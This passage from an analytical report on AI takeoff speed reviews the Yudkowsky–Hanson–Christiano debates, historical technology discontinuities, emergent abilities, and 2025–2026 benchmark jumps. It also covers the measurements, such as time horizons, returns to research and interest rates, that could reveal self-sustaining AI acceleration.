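Yudkowsky accepts the first step in a weak sense but rejects the second, because a design with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the effect. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but this slightly worse version gave nobody any warning. Similarly, AlphaFold, the predecessor of AlphaFold 2, was not accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

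These examples show that the second step doesn't always hold, but Yudkowsky chose them because they support him. We would need to check the historical record to learn how often technologies behave like this. The argument also leaves open how long before the best AI the worse version comes. Governments can respond if the gap is five years, but if it is five days, the argument is almost useless even though it is correct.

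Competition is a reason to expect a longer gap. In another part of his exchange with Yudkowsky and other readers, Christiano said that the more people have searched an area, the more confident he is that a large improvement will take a lot of work. A small team can find a large improvement in a field that few people think is worth searching. He attributed the sudden progress in Go to a lack of earlier effort, since DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars by the time AI approached human level, so that any easy improvement would already have been found.

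Yudkowsky said his model pretty much ruled out such spending before the end. He also doubted that competitors would be close enough behind to matter, given how far ahead DeepMind seemed at the time. Competition does make it less likely that a large gain goes unnoticed, but it is less effective at preventing a jump from an idea that nobody could have found earlier because the idea depended on a recent discovery or larger computers.

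The argument that knowledge accumulates piece by piece comes from Robin Hanson, who debated the speed of takeoff with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly and rapidly improving itself.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. Few people have understood a new technology so early. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

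Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. If intelligence is like that, no small project could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself in private.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his feedback loop was too weak. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes a new input. The mouse made Engelbart's engineers slightly faster but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the designer. That difference is real, but Hanson's problem remains, because an AI might also need thousands of small insights and would have to find them itself, faster than the rest of the world combined.

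Hanson also listed conditions that would help one competitor pull far ahead. One was "lumpy" design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks make a large lead less likely, because rivals can copy what they learn about the leader. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry spread much more evenly than the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated every competitor. An AI company that kept its methods secret would make it harder for rivals to catch up, even if progress were gradual.

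Even people who expect a gradual takeoff expect rapid change. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's reply about apes, notes that his continuous takeoff is much faster than anyone with a mainstream view expects.

### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted a prediction they disagreed about that would be resolved before any takeoff. In November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. According to Christiano's account, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6, at 4%.

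In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that each system solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Manifold's market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter under the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

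Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so the win doubled the odds in his favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10% (0.92/0.84). But Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal unlikely. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If that is right, the result also favours many people who may disagree with Yudkowsky about takeoff.

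Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Moving from odds of 30 to 70 to even odds would mean treating the medal as about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He added that he would change his mind less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, and that is how AI won in 2025.

He also explained why the forecast was a weak test. Olympiad performance had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't show whether trends usually hold. Few people had invested in automated mathematical proof, so it also couldn't show whether progress is smooth in fields where many people invest. The forecast mainly tested his intuition about a subject he had never worked in.

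The final step to gold was also fairly small. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out before the 2025 contest that a specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) gives Google's scores as 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The difference is worth one problem, at seven points each, though the 2025 system worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The path from silver to gold could support the case for gradual progress, although few people had expected gold so soon, which could support the case for a jump.

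Yudkowsky had suggested other events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. That doubling is much closer to what they disagree about. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, and suggested that Yudkowsky could win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But Christiano found the bet unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the world ended.

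## How often has technology jumped, and has AI?

Yudkowsky and Christiano each argued from a few examples that supported his view. AI Impacts studied a larger set to learn how often technologies had jumped in the past and whether AI was likely to. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of transatlantic messages.

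The researchers began with technologies that they or others suspected of having jumped, then looked for measures with enough historical data. For each measure, they decided what the past trend was, such as a straight line or an exponential, and compared every new record with the value the trend predicted. In their example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new invention then reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

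A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. The researchers also judged by eye whether each jump was robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

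Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, since one event can appear in several trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Grace thought closer checking might change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of events gained or lost more than three entries.

### A clear jump and a famous invention without one

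Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. For decades the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen beat that trend by about 57 degrees, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. At that rate, 57 degrees is only ten years of progress. The size of a jump therefore depends on which period we use to calculate the old rate. The choice is easy here only because the faster period came afterwards.

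AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is probably the best-known breakthrough in modern AI. The contest's winners mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. The table shows the size of the jump on three scales, calculated from these figures.

| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress at the old rate | Size of jump |
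| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts likewise found no jump of more than ten years on any of these scales. But such a jump was impossible on the first scale, because even a program that made no mistakes would have gained only 25.8 points. That is 10.75 years of progress in one year, or a jump of 9.75 years. One year's gain is also very little evidence for a trend. AlexNet changed the field because its method kept improving and worked on other problems, which a record in one contest can't measure.

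Penicillin didn't produce a jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis either. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, but it is much less clear that they made explosives more cost-effective.

The explosives example fits a wider pattern in the data. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump of at least ten years and 11 had a large one. Of six trends that came closer to measuring a product's whole purpose, such as the cotton a worker could gin in a day, two had a jump and none had a large one. This gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoother on the things people work hardest to improve, though six trends is a very small sample.

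### What the record implies for AI

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but that isn't an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says that it chose cases without a formal procedure and that the set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, because the researchers were looking for them. It therefore treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they examined some trends for only a short part of their history.

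*A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey of 50 technologies that found a "big" jump in 12. Its author supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the proportion to 4 in 50, or 8%. The one-third is a guess, but one would expect a less selective list to give a figure well below 32%.

Turning such proportions into a forecast for AI is even harder, because the result depends on whether jumps are counted by year or by record. On average, each of AI Impacts' trends had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance per decade. Counted by record, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If AI sets ten records a year on some measure, that rate implies a 13% chance of a jump every year (1 − 0.986^10), more than a hundred times the 0.1% a year that the same data imply when jumps are counted by year.

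Years of progress are also a poor unit for measuring jumps in AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would be a factor of ten billion and a 100-year jump would be a factor of 10^100. We can doubt jumps that large without a historical survey. A two-year jump, or a hundredfold increase, could matter enormously in AI, but AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small.

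The choice of trend can matter as much as the choice of unit. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. People who expect AI progress to accelerate will find fewer jumps in the same data.

AI Impacts concluded that the default chance of a particular large jump around the arrival of AGI was "quite low", and found the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". That is a fair reading of the record for jumps equal to a decade or more of progress. Evidence about smaller jumps, which could still surprise an AI company or a government, has to come from AI itself.

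### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, language models seemed to provide evidence of sudden jumps in AI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as three-digit addition, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply.

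Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. Most of the claimed cases used measures that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the answer, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden leap in the score.

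| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Suppose each question has ten independent steps, and a model scores only if it gets all ten right. When its accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, it gets an average of one and a half more steps right, but its score rises more than fivefold. At 50% it already gets half the steps right, but on a test of 200 questions it would average 0.2 correct answers and would usually score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic and saw much smoother improvement. By choosing harsher measures, they also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported this.

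Later work supports part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On several tests, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained with smoother measures. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task let smaller models cross the threshold. This helped the researchers predict when larger models would cross it without that training.

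Some thresholds are real, but gradual progress can still cross them. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. Someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly will get little use out of a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, but a lot out of one that does so 95% of the time.

Scores with a maximum can also hide progress. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI progress has been smooth and that its returns are falling. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But halving a model's errors adds 20 points when they fall from 40% to 20% and only five when they fall from 10% to 5%. His chart of smooth progress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he calculated the "observed" line from the growth of training compute with a formula that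 makes it smooth. Results from 2026 have since made his conclusion out of date.

### Sixfold, sixtyfold, and a change of software

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on unfamiliar games without instructions. It is the test on which ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. At the start of 2026, AI could barely attempt it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gives a best score of 0.50% at launch. The later scores come from ARC Prize, except GPT-5.6 Sol's, which comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). All are for games that ARC Prize keeps off the public site.

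| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The last step is the easiest to explain because the model didn't change between the two September scores. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

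OpenAI had shown in July how much this matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. Fixing both problems raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later added a separate ranking that uses a version of the change.

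The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise that better memory software can't explain.

The scoring may account for some of it. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and a model can't reach it without passing the other four.

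These rules act like the ten-step task. In the following invented cases, a model has the same chance of passing each level it reaches.

| Chance of passing each level | Moves compared with the human baseline | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Twice as many | 3% |
| 70% | One and a half times as many | 13% |
| 90% | The same | 69% |

Two equal steps in ability, with two equal cuts in wasted moves, raise the score from 3% to 13% and then to 69%. The real climb from 7.8% to 62.7% could therefore reflect a much less dramatic improvement in play. People are also scored against the median number of moves among those who finished a level, so anyone who needs more moves loses credit, and anyone who doesn't finish gets none. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

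ARC Prize squared the ratio to separate models that play almost as well as people from those that waste moves. It had expected AI to keep wasting more moves than people. It now describes something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a human once it understands how a game works. If each game's threshold for that understanding were different and the thresholds were spread widely, the average score over 55 games would still climb gradually. Such a fast climb therefore suggests that many games had the same obstacle.

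It is less clear what the obstacle was. Memory was probably part of it, since better memory software raised Astra's score above 96% even without extended reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes scores on the test to perception rather than planning, because models receive the games as grids of numbers. But an experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* counts against perception as a general explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on two games without special software. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built, it still scored zero on one but scored 97.1% on the other, so it could evidently read that game well enough to win it.

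By May, other people were getting high scores out of existing models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported results of 38.1% and 63.1% on the public games, when the best official score on the hidden ones was no more than 1.5%. The two sets are too different for a direct comparison, and designers could tailor their software to games they had already seen. Even so, existing models had some of the ability before the official scores rose. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that companies would build the best of these outside ideas into their own models. That would look like a jump on a test that allows no outside help, and so would the effect of training on large numbers of similar games, which the paper also warns about.

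Under AI Impacts' method, whether Astra came early or late depends on the trend line used. From March to 24 July the best score rose by 29.66 points, or about 7.4 points a month. Astra added another 32.5 points in 41 days, which is 4.4 months of progress at that rate, so it came about three months early. An exponential through the same two earlier scores would make Astra late, but it gives an impossible score of 120% for the day Astra came out. The comparison with March is also inexact. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that invited models to carry notes forward, and the organisation didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost.

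ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Its staff had watched all these models play, so their judgement deserves weight. Astra impressed them by turning games into a compact algebraic notation, but they had already seen other models do something similar less precisely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had translated the games into algebra six weeks earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also beat five public games that no model had beaten before.

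Most likely, AI became much better at these games within a few months, the scoring made the improvement look steeper than it was, and the harness accounted for all of the final step to 99.9%. Rapid improvement over several models from two companies is different from a single invention that raises performance far above the trend.

### FrontierMath and the missing middle

The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to Astra's 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI rounds to 98% and treats as the test's ceiling. But in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, replaced that tier's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

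The correction can't explain much of the rise. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 42% of the original answers in this tier were wrong and that models got no credit on those problems. A perfect mathematician would then have scored 58%, and a model that scored 5% would have solved 5/58, or about 9%, of the sound problems. Almost 89 points of the rise would still need another explanation, unless the problems that Epoch AI removed were also much harder than the rest.

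Better mathematical ability is the obvious explanation, since a change of memory software is much less likely to help with these answers than with a game. But the two scores are fourteen months apart, and either a jump or a steady climb could connect them. If the odds of solving a problem rose by a constant factor every month, that factor would be 1.6. The score would be 26% after four months and 59% after seven, then take another seven months to reach 97.6%. The middle months alone would look like a sudden surge, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

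The problems are also similar in difficulty, because they were all meant to be at the edge of what specialists can do. A model that becomes good enough for some of them may soon be good enough for most. The rise therefore shows that AI crossed a demanding level of mathematical ability in little over a year. The test can't measure how far past that level it went, because a model ten times better than Astra could gain only another 2.4 points.

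## What measurements would show a self-sustaining acceleration?

AI test scores can rise quickly because companies are spending more, because someone has found a better method, or because AI is improving AI. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI improves AI enough that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. The table shows what to expect under that hypothesis and two alternatives.

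| | Growing inputs drive progress | AI gives a temporary boost | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability trend | Steady while inputs keep growing | Speeds up, then slows | Keeps speeding up |
| Algorithmic progress with staff and compute fixed | Slows from the start | Speeds up, then slows | Keeps speeding up |
| Generation time | Roughly constant | Falls, then levels off | Falls, unless each loop brings a bigger gain instead |
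| Economy | No unusual growth | Perhaps faster growth for a while | Faster growth only if economically useful abilities accelerate too |

The best test would be to freeze staff and compute and measure how fast algorithms improve, but no company is likely to do that just to find out. Every published trend comes from a period when both inputs were growing fast, and that growth can look like feedback. Suppose the returns to research are 1, so that algorithmic efficiency eventually grows as fast as research inputs do. If companies went from doubling their inputs each year to tripling them, efficiency would eventually go from doubling to tripling each year too, a 58% faster growth rate (ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.58) without any help from AI.

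Research inputs are also changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be fairly small, but measuring research effort by counting staff would miss this growth.

### How much data would it take?

In an invented example, capability first doubles in six months whether the growth exponent is 1.2 or 0.8. The two exponents lead to very different futures, but one doubling raises the growth rate by only 15% at 1.2 and lowers it by only 13% at 0.8.

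| Doubling | Length if p = 1.2 | Length if p = 0.8 | Total time if p = 1.2 | Total time if p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 40.3 |

After two doublings, the explosive path is less than two months ahead of the one that fizzles out. After five, it is 17 months ahead, but by then capability has risen 32-fold.

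Present measurements are too rough to detect the early difference. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The growth rate could be about 20% higher or lower than the central estimate, which is more than one doubling of capability would change it. Two independent estimates with this precision would have to differ by about a third for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With an exponent of 1.2, capability would have to double just over twice to produce that difference.

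Another approach is to estimate p, the exponent in the growth equation, directly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes calculating it over a moving window of time, as the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1%. Small measurement errors become larger errors in p, because p comes from comparing two growth rates, each of which comes from comparing two measurements.

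Suppose that capability doubles every six months, so the true exponent is 1, and that researchers measure it at the start, after six months and after a year. The correct values are 1, 2 and 4. A 10% error in the middle measurement would lead them to conclude either that progress is slowing, with an estimated exponent of 0.60 if the measurement is too high, or that an explosion is under way, with an estimate of 1.44 if it is too low.

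The usual estimate of the returns to research divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues point out works only while progress is roughly steady. The method is therefore least reliable when an acceleration is starting. Suppose again that the returns are 1 and that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If research effort suddenly starts growing tenfold a year, efficiency takes time to respond, and the ratio at first drops to ln 3/ln 10, or 0.48. The returns would seem to have halved even though they had not changed.

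### Can any finite record confirm an explosion?

Ord points out that whether capability would reach infinity depends on the whole curve relating capability to the speed of progress, including the part nobody has reached yet. Whatever the pace of growth now, it can speed up or fade later. Even with better measurements, no finite amount of data can confirm an explosion or rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

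Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure follows the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and is finite at every date, even though it looks as if it is heading for infinity. Someone who fitted the growth equation to this curve at months 2 and 3 would get an exponent of 2.6 and predict infinite capability at about month 5, when capability on Ord's curve is only 3.5 times its starting level.

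The tests in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* are sensible but have the same limit, because nobody can apply them to periods that haven't happened. The paper divides the record into periods wherever the trend seems to change. Supporting a claim of a singularity requires at least one period with an exponent above 1 and no sign that outside limits are holding progress back. Ruling one out requires an exponent at or below 1 in every period, even after allowing for error. Another test is whether the estimated growth is compatible with limits on memory, data transfer, power and cooling.

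Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to detect than a path to infinity because, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, it can be present one year and gone the next. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion is stricter and requires the acceleration to persist as technology advances. Good enough data could therefore show that AI is currently sustaining its own acceleration, but not that it will continue to do so.

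Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the exponent is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. The most important are those for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

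Doubling times don't show how often a company can use its improved AI in further research. If one company doubles capability every month and another raises it 64-fold every six months, both have a doubling time of one month, but the first can use its improved AI in six rounds of research while the second completes one. Public release dates don't show this reliably either, since companies also time releases for commercial and safety reasons.

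### What do the current readings show?

METR's time horizon has clearly grown faster in recent years. According to Tadepalli, it doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (interval 162 to 223 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a growth rate 2.2 times the average for the whole series. METR calculated the 89-day figure before a correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

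A self-sustaining acceleration would look like this at first, but more spending or a single change of method could produce the same pattern. The trend includes the benefit of more training compute. Tadepalli's central estimate is that software accounts for 46% of the trend, so software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days (131/0.46). His plausible range of 31% to 71% gives 185 to 423 days. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, we would need separate estimates for successive periods, to see whether the software-only doubling time is falling. With ranges this wide, we could miss even a large change.

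The series is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. Ord notes that METR's tasks take skilled people at most 16 hours, and that METR says the current version can't measure longer horizons. To follow three more doublings, METR would need tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, and enough skilled people to time them. At 131 days per doubling, it would need those tasks in just over a year.

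Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on more than one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in 2024, and by September 2026 it estimated that the score had risen about 14 points a year since then. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues treats capability as the exponential of the index, so a straight line on the index means steady exponential growth in capability. A single increase in pace followed by two years at a steady rate looks more like the result of a change in method or spending than of feedback that keeps getting stronger.

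But a steady line is weak evidence against feedback too. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If the exponent for efficiency were 1.2, one tripling would raise the growth rate of efficiency by 25% (3^0.2), and the index would go from 14 points a year to nearly 16. If the exponent were 0.8, the index would slow to a little under 13 points a year. Both results assume that compute's contribution stays the same, and slightly slower growth in compute could hide the difference.

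AI companies have more direct measures, though so far these show how much work AI is doing more clearly than how fast research is going. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

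Claude's share of the work doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Outsiders can't check the measure because Anthropic published only totals, without the list of tasks or their ratings, so Tadepalli couldn't use it to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research.

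Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of choices about AI research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Leading models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

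Almost all of these figures are rising, which is good evidence that AI contributes more to AI research than it did in 2024. But they don't measure how much more research gets done. Some of the eightfold increase in code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and the 64% win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning choices were.

### Would the economy show it?

If AI transforms the economy, growth should eventually rise. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. In his model, if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, computers and software ("information capital") account for a growing share of production. Because the economy can keep producing more information capital, growth keeps speeding up.

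In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data. Most of the data ended by 2015.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear, with an elasticity close to 1 |
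| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it was about 1% a year in 2000–14 and had peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes |
| Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? | No |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, slowly |
| Are official statistics hiding rapid productivity growth? | No sign of it |

Nordhaus counted economic growth of 20% a year as a singularity. In his simulation, the economy reaches that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. The actual share was around 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so at that pace it would take about 85 years to reach 80%. His 2021 version still put 20% growth at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

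The tests were a reasonable check on whether information technology had already begun to transform the economy, and it evidently hadn't. They are much weaker as a forecast, because extending a slow trend in a straight line assumes that it won't accelerate, which is the point in dispute. The mechanism also differs from AI improving AI. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* observes, growth in the simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. An AI that made research ten times as fast would change that rate, and economic data from before 2015 couldn't show whether such an AI was coming.

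Financial markets might react earlier, because prices depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue from standard theory that expecting transformative AI raises real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer will want to borrow now and save less, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. When the economists first made this argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

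A simplified version of the theory shows how strong the signal would be. Economists often write the real interest rate as

r = δ + h + γg

where δ is people's impatience, h is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose that δ is 1%, h is zero, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, which gives a rate of 3%. Investors then begin to think that AI might raise growth to 20% a year from year 15 onwards. The table gives the resulting yearly rate on a 30-year loan, calculated by averaging the value of a payment in year 30 over the two possible futures.

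| Chance that growth takes off in year 15 | Rate on a 30-year loan |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

Low interest rates would therefore be strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect a takeoff. They would tell us little about whether investors see a 20% chance of one, because that would raise rates by only 0.7 percentage points, and government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily hide an effect of that size. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, since companies borrowing heavily to build data centres could push rates up even if nobody expected explosive growth.

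Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth AI produces. If AI only made existing goods more plentiful, an extra dollar would be worth less to people in a richer future, and the argument would work. If AI created things that money can't buy now, such as a cure for ageing, an extra dollar might be worth more later. People might then save more, and interest rates could fall as expectations of AI progress rose. In any case, rates can show only what investors believe, and investors can't see a company's unpublished research.

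Algorithmic progress could also accelerate without output accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities to keep improving. Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of each algorithmic gain carries over to them.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by 15% but also makes further gains 19% less useful for broad tasks (2^−0.3 = 0.81). The growth rate of broad capabilities, the ones most businesses pay for, then falls by about 7% with each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93), even though algorithmic efficiency is growing faster.

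This could happen if AI became superhuman at problems whose answers a computer can check but lacked the data to learn messier work. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while most industries changed little. This gap may not last, because a narrow system could discover how AI could learn from far fewer examples, which would help with the messier work too.

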